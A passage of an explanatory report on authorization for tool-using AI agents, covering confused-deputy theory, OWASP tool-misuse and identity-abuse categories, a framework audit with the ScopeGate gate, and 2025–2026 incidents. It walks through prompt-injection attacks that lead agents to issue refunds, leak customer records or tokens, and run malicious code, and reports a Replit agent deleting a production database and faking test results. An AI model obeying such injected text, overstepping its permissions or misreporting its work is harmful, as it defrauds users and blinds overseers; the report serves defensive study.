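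| Who makes the choice | A user of the compiler | Another app | The sender of an email |
| What they choose | (SYSX)BILL as the output file | Which device to switch on or off | The attacker's account and 400 euros |
| What the system checks | The compiler may write in SYSX | Settings may switch these devices | The agent may issue refunds |

The check in the last row gives the correct answer each time, but it covers only the deputy, not who chose the target.

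Some writers define the confused deputy more narrowly. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) requires an authenticated user who starts the task and lacks a permission that the agent has. If **R** is the set of permitted accesses, written as pairs of a subject and a resource, the condition is

(s_user, s_target) ∉ **R** and (s_agent, s_target) ∈ **R**

For example, an employee asks the agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee is not allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, and it shows them. The user at Tymshare also fits this definition. Variant A does not, because the email's sender has not logged in. It still does not fit if we treat the shop as the user, because the shop is entitled to issue refunds. The definition therefore leaves out most indirect injections, although they have the same structure as the compiler case. Like Buckley and Schroeder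 de Witt's formula, it would also count an honest customer's approved refund if she logged in to ask for it.

Quarkslab, a security company, built a small medical assistant that shows both kinds of case. The user logs in as patient 1, and the assistant has a tool that takes a patient number from the model and returns that patient's history. When the user asked for another patient's history, the assistant supplied it. Quarkslab then added a line to the system prompt limiting the assistant to the logged-in patient, and the same request failed. But the assistant still supplied patient 2's history when it read an HTML file with a hidden comment claiming that a study required the full history.

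The model in this demonstration was Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, and a newer one might have ignored the comment. But Quarkslab's fix does not depend on the model, because the tool itself compares the requested number with the patient number in the login session and rejects the request if they differ. A shorter version of the tool takes no patient number and always fetches the record of whoever is logged in. This is close to Hardy's idea, because the login now both identifies the record and authorizes access to it. It works well for an assistant that needs only one patient's record, but not for the shop's agent, which has to pay many different people.

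### What changes when the deputy contains a model

The compiler followed fixed rules, so the user could choose where the debugging output went but could not make the compiler perform a different operation. The support agent, however, chooses its own tool calls, so the attacker can influence both the operation and its target. He can also supply a false reason, such as a notice that the shop has approved the refund.

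Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, list three differences from the operating-system case:

- The decision depends on the prompt and is probabilistic. The same email may produce a refund on Monday and none on Tuesday, so a test that the agent passes once proves little.
- Rights come from several parties, including the user, the company that runs the agent and sometimes other agents.
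- The attacker's request arrives as part of a document or email. On Android, the system knew which app had sent a message and could look up its permissions. The shop's harness sees only a call from its own agent.

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) instead distinguish a traditional deputy, which is unsure which principal it is serving, from an agent, which is unsure what its principal intended. This fits variant A quite well, since the agent is trying to serve the shop throughout and is mistaken about what the shop has approved. But their own example is an agent that cannot tell a user's request to fetch a page from the instructions on that page. Such an agent is also confused about whose request it is following, so an agent can make both mistakes at once.

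Capabilities would still help. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* repeats Hardy's advice for agents: combine the designation of a resource with the authorization to use it. Suppose the shop replaces the agent's general permission to issue refunds with one capability per order. Each capability can refund only the card used for that order, and only up to the order's price. The attacker in variant A has never ordered anything, so no capability can send money to his account, even if his email misleads the model.

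An agent with capabilities for thirty open orders can still choose the wrong one. A real customer could send the same false notice and get a refund that the shop had not approved. In Hardy's design, the compiler's code fixes which capability belongs to which output, whereas an agent's model matches capabilities to purposes each time, using text that may include the attacker's. An agent therefore cannot be relied on to meet Miller and colleagues' condition that the deputy must remember what each key is for.

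Surapani and colleagues are more optimistic, writing that the confused deputy "cannot arise" where every component can use only the references it holds. That seems too strong if misleading instructions can make a component use the wrong reference. They also warn that a capability as broad as "the email interface" still grants too much, and they found no agent framework that applies this restriction throughout.

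*DelegateGuard* (2026), which proposes capabilities tied to a purpose, also proves that if a monitor ignores the content and quantity of the data passing through it, it cannot prevent leaks to a destination that is both authorized and visible to outsiders. The support agent must be able to answer the people who write to it, so a capability to reply to the attacker is legitimate, and that reply could include other customers' records.

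### An audit of agent frameworks

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined what common agent frameworks do after a model requests a harmful call. A framework is a software library that gives developers a ready-made harness. The paper is a June 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher, so its measurements need repeating, but the code is public.

The audit distinguishes capability gating from per-call authorization. Capability gating determines which tools the agent can call. ("Capability" here means a tool, not a capability in Hardy's technical sense.) Per-call authorization determines whether a specific call, with its argument values, is allowed for this principal in this session. Frameworks often also check a call's format, for instance that the account number is text, but an attacker's account number passes that check too. Without a further check,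 the model in effect authorizes its own request.

Mellafe Zuvic treats the surrounding software as the deputy and the model as an untrusted reader of text. Quarkslab similarly calls the tool the deputy. In the table above, the deputy is the whole agent, but the event described is the same. The narrower usage is useful in practice because it identifies the part that a developer can fix.

The audit covered the public source code of three products at fixed versions. It looked for a deterministic check on argument values that runs before the tool and blocks the call if anything goes wrong.

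- **LangChain and LangGraph**, two related frameworks, look up the tool under the name the model gave, usually check the format of the arguments, and run it. Developers can add a step in which a person approves the call, but it is not there by default.
- **LlamaIndex** checks that a tool of that name exists and runs it with the model's arguments. Human approval exists only where the author of a tool has built it in.
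- **Stripe Agent Toolkit**, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe, lets developers limit the available actions and the scope of the access key. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, currency and customer the model has chosen.

By default, all three products have capability gating but not per-call authorization. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine Stripe's remote server, which may add its own checks, and does not claim to have found a vulnerability in any of the products. Their documentation leaves authorization to the developer. This is defensible, since a general-purpose library has no record of which refunds a particular shop has approved. But a developer who connects a payment tool without adding authorization checks will have built a confused deputy.

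To demonstrate this, Mellafe Zuvic wrote two LangChain tools for an imaginary merchant, one to change the merchant's payout account and one to issue refunds. The test used a fixed output instead of a live model, and that output requested changing the payout account to the attacker's. LangChain ran the call through its normal path, and the simulated merchant's account changed. A companion test with LlamaIndex had the same result. Because the harmful request was fixed, these tests show only how the frameworks handle such a request. They do not measure how often a model would make one.

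#### How often models attempt the call

For that, the paper draws on a separate benchmark by the same researcher. The benchmark's "task-aligned" injections present the harmful action as a necessary part of the user's task, as the false notice in variant A does. The model fails a trial if it requests the unauthorized call or reproduces a planted secret.

The mean attempt rate was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models and 0.189 for 15 flagships. The paper reports no paired confidence interval for this comparison, and rates varied widely between models. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air made the attempt every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did, and some flagships had high rates. The cheaper models are those Mellafe Zuvic considers suitable for high-volume work, but the paper has no data on which models companies use.

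These rates count attempts, and the test environment blocked any real effect. On average, the cheaper models tried the unauthorized action in about 60 per cent of trials (a rate of 0.603). In a live system, an attack succeeds only if the agent also has the necessary permission and the harness executes the call.

The wording of the injection made a large difference for some models. Mistral Large attempted the action in 2.7 per cent of trials with a crude injection and 45.9 per cent with a task-aligned one. Gemma 3 12B's rate rose from zero to 57.1 per cent. For Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, the rate rose from 32 to 52 per cent in English, which was not statistically significant, but fell from 24 to 4 per cent in Spanish. All these paired tests used one person's collection of attacks, one delivery method and single-turn conversations.

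#### ScopeGate

The paper's proposed remedy, ScopeGate, is a program that sits between the model and the tools and decides on each call without using a model. It has five stages:

1. **Scope.** It denies the call if the operator's policy does not list the tool.
2. **Authorization.** It denies the call if a restricted argument, such as an account or a web address, has a value outside the permitted set.
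3. **Money ceiling.** The amount of a payment or refund must be a finite number between zero and a fixed limit.
4. **Idempotency.** Where the policy requires it, the call must come with a key from a trusted source, which helps to prevent the same operation from running repeatedly.
5. **Default deny.** Only a call that passes every check may run, and any error in the checking counts as a denial.

No part of the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly. An injected email can change the account number in the requested call but not the set of accounts ScopeGate checks it against. In the payout demonstration, that set contained only the merchant's own account, so ScopeGate denied the call at the authorization stage.

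Mellafe Zuvic then tried to get past the check with 48 prepared calls, and ScopeGate allowed none of them. The calls used lookalike letters, invisible characters, arguments of the wrong type or odd amounts, or omitted the key. The exercise was useful because an earlier version had let through an amount of "not a number", a special value that is never greater than a limit.

In another test, GLM-5.2 played the attacker for 40 rounds and received ScopeGate's reason for each denied call. All 29 of its unauthorized attempts failed. The other rounds produced nine malformed outputs and two harmless calls, which ScopeGate allowed. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a simulated payment service.

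The numbers are small. Even if the 29 attempts had been independent trials, no successes would be compatible with a true success rate of almost 10 per cent. The 48 prepared calls are not a random sample, and the person who chose them also wrote the program. Mellafe Zuvic says that the results cover only these attacks and this budget, and that ScopeGate limits the damage from an injection but does not prevent it. ScopeGate has no effect on what the model writes to the user or on tools that bypass it.

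The example also favours the method, because a merchant normally has one payout account, so the permitted set is short and rarely changes. The shop in variant A pays refunds to thousands of customers and would have to derive the permitted account for each refund from its order records. That would stop the attacker, who has never ordered anything. But if he had bought a 500-euro lamp the month before, his account would be in the records, and a 400-euro refund could be under the ceiling. The call could then pass every stage without anyone having approved it. To catch it, the shop would have to compare the call with the accounts department's list of approved refunds.

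## Tool misuse

The unapproved refund in variant A looks like any other refund in the shop's log because the support agent used a tool it has permission to use. Security specialists call this "tool misuse." Two OWASP documents from December 2025 define the term but differ on whether tool misuse requires an attacker.

### OWASP's two definitions

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) lists tool misuse as T2, one of 17 threats to agents. It occurs when attackers use deceptive prompts or commands to make an agent abuse its tools while "operating within authorized permissions". According to OWASP, such attacks are hard to detect because an agent can chain tools into long sequences of actions that look legitimate. An attack counts as T2 however the attacker's text reaches the agent. In some of OWASP's scenarios it arrives by prompt injection, and in others the attacker plants false information in the agent's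 long-term memory or in a database that the agent searches.

OWASP (2025) consulted more than 100 experts for its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, whose second entry, ASI02, is "Tool Misuse and Exploitation". According to *OWASP ASI02*, a guide by Galileo, which sells AI monitoring software, the entry covers an agent that stays within its privileges but uses a legitimate tool in an unsafe or unintended way, for example by deleting valuable data. The guide gives four causes: prompt injection, misalignment (the model pursues something other than what people want), unsafe delegation and ambiguous instructions. LatticeFlow AI, another vendor, lists the same four.

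Of these causes, only prompt injection requires an attacker, so ASI02 is broader than T2. OWASP's longer list covers agents that do harm without malicious input under a separate threat, T7, "misaligned and deceptive behaviors".

### Wrong arguments, wrong purposes and harmful chains

OWASP's scenarios for T2 include three different kinds of failure, and a check that catches one may miss the others.

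- **A permitted tool with a wrong argument.** An attacker tricks a booking agent into reserving 500 seats instead of one. The agent has chosen the right tool, and only the number is wrong. If the company knows what numbers are reasonable, it can enforce a limit of, say, ten seats per booking.
- **A permitted tool for a wrong purpose.** An attacker tricks a document-processing agent into producing malicious documents and sending them to many people, as part of a phishing attack. The agent may handle similar documents and recipients every day, so a check for unusual values may find nothing. OWASP recommends limiting how often an agent can use a tool, which would reduce the number of victims but let the first documents through.
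- **A chain of permitted calls with a forbidden result.** An attacker gets a customer-service agent to extract the records of high-value customers and send them out through an automated email system. The agent needs both tools for its normal work. The harm comes from putting the output of one into the other.

Whether a tool call has a wrong argument or a wrong purpose depends on what the agent should have done instead. Suppose the shop has approved a 400-euro refund for a customer, and the attacker gets the agent to replace her account number with his. The refund call is then correct except for one argument. In variant A, the shop has not approved any refund, so the call would be wrong with any account number, and the agent is using the refund tool for a wrong purpose.

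### Variant B, call by call

Variant B, in which the agent mails other customers' records to the attacker, is a harmful chain. Suppose the attacker writes that the courier has mixed up several parcels in his street, and asks the shop to send him the details of everyone affected. The agent then makes these calls:

| Call | Why the shop permits it |
|---|---|
| Read the attacker's email | The agent reads everything sent to the support address |
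| Look up Rosa, a customer in the same street | The agent may look up any customer whose order a complaint concerns |
| Look up four more customers in that street | The same reason |
| Send the attacker an email with all five names, addresses and orders | The agent may reply to anyone who writes in |

Couriers sometimes mix up parcels, so a careful employee might look up the same five records. The employee would then reply that the shop is sorting out the problem, without including anyone's details. Both replies follow the same lookups, use the same tool and go to the same address, and differ only in their contents.

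If the shop checks each call separately, a sequence passes whenever every call in it passes. The shop could make the individual checks stricter. Restricting lookups to the customer who wrote the email would stop variant B, but it would also prevent the agent from resolving real mix-ups. Restricting replies to registered customers would not stop an attacker who is registered.

The shop could also scan outgoing emails for personal data. But most replies to customers contain some, usually the customer's own. Rosa's address can appear in an email to her but not in one to her neighbour, so the scanner has to identify whose address it is. It could compare each email with the customer database and block any details that belong to someone other than the recipient. This would catch an address copied word for word, but the attacker could ask the agent to encode the list or translate it into another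 language. A more reliable check would track the data from the lookup to the email, which requires examining more than one call at a time.

OWASP likewise says that agents in general can get around the intended controls by combining tools, even if each tool enforces its own restrictions. In its example, an agent retrieves sensitive data through an external interface and includes it in a response to the user.

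### Authorized for whom, and for what task?

In its longer description of T2, OWASP says that tool misuse leads to "unauthorized data access" while the agent stays within "granted permissions". These phrases are consistent if the permissions are the agent's and the access is unauthorized because the attacker has no right to the data or because the task does not call for it.

An entry in the shop's permission table names a principal and an action, such as "support agent: issue refunds". It does not record whose words prompted a call or what task the call serves. The refund in variant A therefore gets a different name depending on which question one asks about it:

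| Question about the 400-euro refund | Answer | Resulting name |
|---|---|---|
| May the support agent issue refunds? | Yes | Tool misuse |
| May the sender of the email issue refunds? | No | Privilege escalation, in the sense of borrowed authority |
| Did the shop approve this refund? | No | Privilege escalation, in the sense of excess over the task |

Companies that explain ASI02 to their customers disagree about whether tool misuse can involve privilege escalation. Adversa AI, a security company, writes that in tool misuse the agent has authorized access, so it is "not a privilege escalation". That follows only if escalation means that the agent exceeds its own permissions. Galileo lists privilege escalation as one way an agent's memory, choice of tools and delegation can contribute to misuse. Both terms can apply to the same attack, because "tool misuse" describes what the agent did with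 its permissions and "escalation" describes what the attacker obtained.

What counts as tool misuse also depends on how precisely a company writes its permissions. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* observes that an agent can be "working as designed" while taking steps that a person would be unlikely to approve. It attributes this to unclear boundaries, overly broad permissions and loosely governed tools. If the shop permits the agent to pay only refunds on the accounts department's list, the call in variant A exceeds the agent's permissions and no longer meets OWASP's condition for tool misuse, even though the email and the model's response are unchanged.

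Even carefully written permissions cannot rule out all tool misuse. An agent that answers letters, for example, needs some freedom in what it writes and to whom, and the company cannot list every acceptable reply in advance.

### Misuse without escalation

Agents can misuse tools without any attacker. Suppose the shop's manager tells the support agent to "refund last week's lamp orders". She means only the orders that customers have returned, but the agent refunds all 200. It has used a permitted tool in a way nobody intended, which fits Galileo's account of ASI02 but not T2. This is not an escalation in the sense of borrowed authority, because the manager is entitled to order refunds and no outsider influenced the agent. The agent exceeded its task if the task is defined by what the manager meant, but not if it is defined by her literal words.

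A destructive error can be much more serious than an unauthorised refund. OWASP describes an incident in which a Replit coding agent hallucinated a database, deleted the real one and produced false test results that hid the failure. OWASP attributes the incident to weak separation between the test and production environments, tools that ran outside a sandbox, and prompts executed without validation. It lists the incident under supply chain attacks, although nobody had attacked the agent. The deletion was also not an escalation through borrowed authority, because the agent did not use its access on behalf of someone who lacked it.

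Adversa AI proposes using "tool misuse" for unintentional harm, as when an agent deletes the wrong folder, and "tool exploitation" for harm caused by an attacker. The distinction is useful, but it conflicts with T2, where tool misuse always involves an attacker. A count of "tool misuse" incidents therefore means little unless its author says which definition it follows.

An attacker may also have the relevant permission already. Suppose an employee of the shop is allowed to issue refunds of up to 500 euros, and he tricks the support agent into paying 400 euros to his own account. This is fraud, and tool misuse under both of OWASP's definitions. But he could have made the same payment himself, so by Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's formula he has not escalated his privileges. He may have used the agent only so that the log would show its name instead of his. If his own limit were 100 euros,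 the 400-euro refund would be an escalation.

OWASP's booking example is ambiguous for the same reason. It does not specify how many seats customers may reserve themselves. If the limit is ten, an attacker who gets the agent to reserve 500 has escalated his privileges, but if any customer may reserve 500 online, he has done nothing he couldn't already do.

Traditional security has a similar category. CAPEC-122, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of attack patterns, describes "privilege abuse", in which an adversary uses functions that should be reserved for administrators but are open to ordinary accounts. The entry distinguishes this from privilege escalation because the adversary never gains higher privileges. Like the employee, this adversary does something that the system permits but its owner does not want. However, the employee is supposed to have his permission, while the adversary has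 access only because someone misconfigured the system.

### A demonstration against two coding agents

In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute published an attack on two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They tested the agents on checking other people's code for security problems, a use that both companies advertise. They added a malicious program to a copy of an open-source library, along with text that misled the agent about the program, and then asked each agent to perform security testing on the library.

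Neither agent had plugins or custom configuration files. Both ran in a mode where an AI classifier handles much of the command approval. In Claude Code, for example, commands the classifier labels safe run automatically, and the agent asks the user only about the others. This lets the user start a long task and leave.

Claude Code and Codex both ran the malicious program on the user's machine without asking for approval. The attack worked on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on Codex with GPT-5.5. Milanov and Khlaaf developed it for Sonnet 4.6 and did not need to change it for the other models. In some runs, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 noticed discrepancies in the added files but ran the program anyway.

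Milanov and Khlaaf report that they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but they give no success rate. The demonstration therefore proves that the attack is possible without showing how often it would work. They stopped once the program had run, and did not try to escape a sandbox or reach other machines.

This is tool misuse in OWASP's sense, because the user had given the agent a tool for running commands, and security testing often involves running programs. "Authorized" here means only that the agent's automatic checks let the command through. The attack is also an escalation in the sense of borrowed authority, because the attacker had no right to run anything on that machine. It may also be a permission gain, because the malicious program, once running, can use whatever rights the agent's commands have without further help from the agent, much as the attacker in variant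 C can use a stolen token directly.

The AI Now Institute concludes that changes to the model cannot fix the problem, because models cannot distinguish untrusted data from safe instructions. It advises against letting an agent read untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or access critical systems, or if people use its output to make security decisions. It considers human approval insufficient because people who have to approve many commands under time pressure stop examining them. It also warns that sandboxes can be flawed. More broadly, it concludes that agents are unfit for safety-critical and national security work. One successful attack on two products can support this conclusion but cannot establish it, and the argument rests mainly on its claim about what models cannot distinguish.

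Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI accepts that claim but not the broad conclusion. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, he blames a common design that combines untrusted data, command execution and a sensitive environment in one process, with only a classifier to guard it. He recommends separating these capabilities and adding stronger controls while the agent runs. An agent that could only read code could not have run the malicious program, but misleading text could still cause it to report that the library is safe. A company that trusted the report might then run the attacker's code itself.

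## Identity and privilege abuse

The shop's log records the refund in variant A under the support agent's name, because the shop gave the agent its own account. Many agents instead work under the name of the person who started them, or through an account that several programs share. Attackers can exploit these arrangements by misleading the model or without involving it.

### From two OWASP entries to one

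OWASP's list of 17 threats has two entries for such attacks. One of them, "privilege compromise" (T3), occurs when attackers exploit weaknesses in permission management to perform unauthorized actions. According to OWASP, this often involves misconfigurations or roles that an agent inherits as it runs. In one scenario, an attacker gets an agent to invoke temporary administrator rights on the pretext of troubleshooting and then exploits a misconfiguration to keep them.

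"Identity spoofing and impersonation" (T9) occurs when attackers exploit authentication mechanisms to impersonate an agent or a user. T9 is mainly about failures of authentication, which establishes who is making a request, whereas T3 is mainly about failures of authorization, which decides whether the requester may do what it asks. T9 also includes the theft of an agent's permanent identity, such as a Microsoft Entra Agent ID, which a company can use to register an agent much as it registers an employee.

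OWASP's Top 10 combines privilege escalation and impersonation in its third entry, ASI03, "Identity and Privilege Abuse". They were previously separate entries, T3 and T9. In *Agentic Security*, a slide deck, project co-lead Sotiropoulos (2026) attributes such abuse to loosely limited permissions and delegation at runtime. An attacker can then escalate privileges, or make one agent pass for another, by exploiting stored credentials, inherited roles or scopes (the operations a credential allows) that were passed on unintentionally. The slide is labelled "Release Candidate", so OWASP's final wording may differ.

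OWASP still has T3 and T9 as separate threats in the updated version of its longer list. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), the post that launched the Top 10, announces this update, which synchronises the longer list with the Top 10. The post associates ASI03 with leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope. Such leaks are a good reason to combine the entries, since authentication accepts the wrong holder and the credential's scope determines how much damage that holder can do.

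T3 and T9 already overlapped. In one T3 scenario, an attacker creates a rogue agent that inherits legitimate credentials, and in one T9 scenario, rogue agents take over resources through inherited privileges. But the combined label makes it less clear what a company needs to fix. If someone steals a token with narrow permissions, the company has to revoke it, whereas if an account has excessive rights, the company has to change its permissions even if nobody has stolen anything.

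### Where an agent's rights come from

An agent may use a user's session, a shared service account or an identity of its own.

Suppose Nina, an employee of the shop, starts an agent that sends its requests with her session token. The shop's servers cannot tell these requests from Nina's own, so they log them under her name. Zealynx's *OWASP ASI03 Explained*, a guide by a company that sells security audits, distinguishes an agent that acts on the user's behalf from one that acts as the user. An agent acting on Nina's behalf would have a limited, revocable share of her rights, and the log would name both of them. According to Zealynx, most agent software does not make this distinction.

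A similar problem occurs on developers' computers. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to other software. Zealynx writes that the official MCP libraries start local tool servers with the developer's user account, environment settings and stored credentials. A tool that only needs to read one folder may therefore also be able to read the developer's cloud keys.

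An agent that uses a person's session can also expose data to everyone who reads its output. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) gives the example of a chief financial officer's agent in a Slack channel. The system checks the officer's permissions when the agent retrieves executives' pay, but not those of the junior analysts who read the answer in the channel.

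A service account belongs to software rather than a person. If a shop's website, nightly billing program and agent all share one, the log records the same account name for all three. OWASP warns that such non-human identities may lack the oversight that comes with user sessions.

Sometimes the agent uses the account of whoever installed it. *ASI03*, a guide by jinnu92 on a personal website, describes a customer service manager, Sarah, who has read-only access to customer records. She asks a question of an agent that runs under the credentials of Priya, a developer who can also change the records. If the agent changes a record while answering Sarah, a log that lists only credentials will show Priya's name.

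Sharing an identity across companies can be worse. Zealynx cites a June 2025 flaw in the MCP server of Asana, which makes project management software. The flaw let a single connection read data from more than one Asana customer.

Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends giving each agent its own identity, a dedicated principal with a named owner and an explicit purpose. The agent's roles should cover only the resources its tasks need, and an audit trail should show what happened.

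The refund in variant A would appear differently in the log under each arrangement:

| Source of the agent's rights | Log entry | Who appears to have acted |
|---|---|---|
| Session of Nina, who started the agent | Nina issued a refund | Nina |
| Account shared with the website and the billing program | The service account issued a refund | Any of the three programs |
| The agent's own account | The support agent issued a refund | The support agent |

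Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI03* summarises the first two problems: actions taken with an inherited token are attributed to the wrong person, and actions taken under a shared identity can't be traced to anyone. Giving the agent its own identity solves both. But the attacker doesn't appear in any of the three log entries, because he only sent an email and never logged in.

A better log could at least help an investigator find him. Adversa AI recommends recording the agent, the user and the task for every action, and Zealynx recommends recording who decided on the action and with what authority. In variant A, no user gave the agent a task, so the useful entry would be the email that started the run. If the harness recorded every text it had put into the context before the refund, an investigator would have a list of possible causes but could not tell from the list which text had caused the refund.

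PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* says that an agent without a distinct identity acts in an "attribution gap" that makes true least privilege impossible. This is correct in one respect for a shared account, which must have every permission that any of its programs needs, so each program also gets permissions that only the others use. Keeping the account's total permissions small would limit the damage but would not close the attribution gap.

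### Excessive and outdated rights

An agent that inherits someone's permissions usually gets more access than its task requires. OWASP calls it "implicit privilege escalation" when an agent inherits excessive permissions from a user session or service token and then performs unauthorized operations. In an example from Adversa AI, a support agent needs to read one customer's record but inherits access to the whole customer database and could export all of it. The agent has this excess access before any attack, and an attacker can then exploit it with a misleading email.

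Permissions can also accumulate. Adversa AI describes a hypothetical agent that a company sets up with email access to summarise support tickets. Over the next five months, the company connects it to the customer database with full administrator rights, then to all chat channels, a second database, file storage and the system that deploys new software. Each addition has a plausible reason, but nobody reviews the total. This is not privilege escalation in the sense of permission gain, because authorised people granted the permissions. Reviewing such permissions is a large job, since Adversa AI cites a CyberArk figure that machine identities outnumber human ones by 82 to 1 in the average enterprise. The figure includes API keys and tokens, so it is not a count of agents.

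Adversa AI also counts "semantic privilege escalation" as identity abuse. In its example, someone asks an agent to prepare for a customer meeting, and the agent, acting within its permissions, also collects confidential legal correspondence about the customer. This classification conflicts with the company's guide to tool misuse, in which authorized access does not count as escalation.

#### Credentials kept in memory

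An agent can also keep rights after the task that needed them ends. PointGuard AI includes "memory-based privilege retention" among the common patterns of ASI03, in which an agent stores credentials or session data that are misused in a later session. Snyk, another security company, warns that an attacker might manipulate an agent that retains its memory of a high-privilege task.

Suppose a technician pastes an administrator's password into a conversation with the support agent so that the agent can repair a damaged record. The agent saves a summary of the conversation, including the password, in its long-term memory. A week later, the attacker emails a question about damaged records, and the agent retrieves the summary. If the agent quotes the summary in its reply, it reveals the password to the attacker.

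If the harness had attached the password to the repair request without showing it to the model, the agent could not have revealed it in an email. But if the harness kept the technician's login open afterwards and used it for the next task, a misleading email could still get the agent to act with the technician's rights.

#### A permission checked too early

PointGuard AI also lists "time-of-check to time-of-use" problems, in which a system checks a permission and relies on the result later, when it may no longer be correct. For example, at nine o'clock a manager at the shop tells an agent to work through the day's refunds. The harness checks that she may order refunds and starts the task. At ten, the shop withdraws her permission, but the agent continues to pay refunds until the evening because the harness does not check again.

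Checking a user's permissions only when a task starts violates Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation. Long-running agents make this gap easy to exploit. An employee whose access expires at noon could start a task at 11:55 and keep benefiting from that access all afternoon, without misleading the model.

### Taking a credential or borrowing the agent's rights

An attacker can use an agent's rights through conversation by supplying text that gets the agent to make tool calls, without ever holding a credential. The attacker can only use the tools the agent has, every call passes through the harness, and the agent has to comply each time.

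An attacker who steals a credential can send requests from his own computer. OWASP says that someone who steals an agent's identity gets long-term access that bypasses the agent's conversational interface and its guardrails. A filter for injected text won't stop him, and neither will a rule that a person must approve each refund if only the harness enforces it. He may also be able to do more than the agent could. The support agent's outgoing mail tool can only send messages, but the token behind it might also let him delete the whole mailbox.

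T9 includes attacks that depend entirely on misleading a model as well as attacks that use stolen credentials. In one of OWASP's scenarios, hidden text tricks an agent into sending malicious emails under a legitimate user's name, though the attacker obtains no password or token. In another, an attacker finds an agent's long-lived token in misconfigured cloud storage and can impersonate the agent, even if it is switched off, until someone revokes or replaces the token.

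A credential can also leak without reaching the attacker. In Sotiropoulos's example for ASI03, a coding assistant holds a powerful token for GitHub, a service where developers store code. The token leaks to a second agent with fewer rights during a handover. The attacker then sends the second agent a request, and that agent uses the token to delete a private code repository or make it public. Sotiropoulos calls the second agent a confused deputy. Because the attacker can use the token's rights by sending requests to the agent, an investigator who finds that a credential leaked cannot conclude that the attacker has it.

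### Variant C, step by step

Variant C begins with borrowed rights and ends with a stolen credential. Suppose a technician has left his own access token for the order database in a note on Rosa's customer record. The attacker emails the support address, claims to work for the company that maintains the database, and asks for the "connection details" on Rosa's record. If the agent believes him, the attack continues as follows:

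| Step | Who makes the request | Whose rights it uses | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up Rosa's record | Support agent | The agent's | Support agent read a record |
| 2. Email the note to the attacker | Support agent | The agent's | Support agent sent an email |
| 3. Present the token to the order database | Attacker | The technician's | Technician connected |
| 4. Export all orders | Attacker | The technician's | Technician exported orders |

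In the first two steps, the attacker depends on the agent. The attack fails if the model recognises the deception or if the harness detects the token in the outgoing email and blocks it. By the third step, neither the model nor the harness can stop him. Even if the shop switched the agent off, he would still have access until the token expired or someone revoked it. He can also do anything the technician's token allows, including things the agent has no tool for, such as changing orders.

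The order database log points to the technician, who did nothing in these four steps. OWASP describes a related scenario under T9, "incriminating another user", in which an attacker performs sensitive actions under someone else's identity so that person is blamed. To clear the technician, an investigator would have to connect the export to the email in step 2, which is in a different log and may be weeks older.

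If the note had contained the agent's own token instead, the export would appear under the agent's name and might look like ordinary work. A request from an unfamiliar network address would be one sign of theft, and Adversa AI recommends treating it as a warning.

### Three cases from 2025 and 2026

#### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft. Businesses connect it to their accounts with other services, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep customer data. The connection uses OAuth, a standard that lets one service access another without the user's password. The business approves the connection once, and Drift receives tokens that it sends with later requests.

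According to Adversa AI, attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and created guest accounts and automated workflows there. They then moved to Drift's cloud storage and stole OAuth tokens belonging to Drift's customers. Between 8 and 18 August, they used these tokens to pose as Drift to Salesforce and exported support cases, contacts and sales data from more than 700 organisations, including the security companies Cloudflare and Zscaler. They searched the exported data for passwords and further keys. A mass revocation on 20 August cut all connections between Drift and Salesforce, and Google's threat researchers published an advisory on 26 August.

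The theft in this account did not depend on misleading language. The attackers did not need to send Drift's model a message, and the theft would have worked the same way if Drift had been an ordinary contact form with the same tokens. No agent had to pass an instruction to another, although Adversa AI also cites the breach as a demonstration of abused trust between agents. The breach is better evidence about long-lived credentials. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, notes that the tokens dated from months earlier, so Salesforce was relying on approvals that customers had given long before the attack.

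#### Perplexity's Comet browser, March 2026

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has a built-in agent that can act on websites where the user has logged in. In March 2026, the security company Zenity disclosed two attacks on Comet. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* reports that both begin with indirect prompt injection, for example through text in a calendar invitation.

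In the first attack, the user asks the agent to do something routine, such as accepting the invitation. The agent reads files on the user's computer and sends their contents to the attacker, while still giving the user the expected answer. Zenity classifies this as a "zero-click" attack because the user does not have to click on anything malicious, though the user must give the agent a task. The attacker uses the agent's access to the files and needs no separate credentials.

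The second attack resembles variant C. The user has authorized the agent to work with a password manager. The injected text gets the agent to use that access for the attacker, who can steal individual passwords or take over the user's account. The attack doesn't require a flaw in the password manager, because the agent's requests arrive in a legitimate, logged-in session. The attacker needs only the injected text to obtain a password, and can then log in without the agent.

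Help Net Security gives no success rate for either attack, so the findings show that the attacks were possible but not how reliable they were. Perplexity had fixed the underlying problem in the browser before Zenity published its findings. Users would still have to change any passwords already stolen, because the fix would not invalidate them.

#### Google's agent platform, July 2026

In July 2026, Fadilpašić reported on a weakness in Google's platform for building AI agents (*Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent*). Security researchers said they had needed only a single edit permission to create a rogue agent, and that one compromised agent could take over every other agent in the same project.

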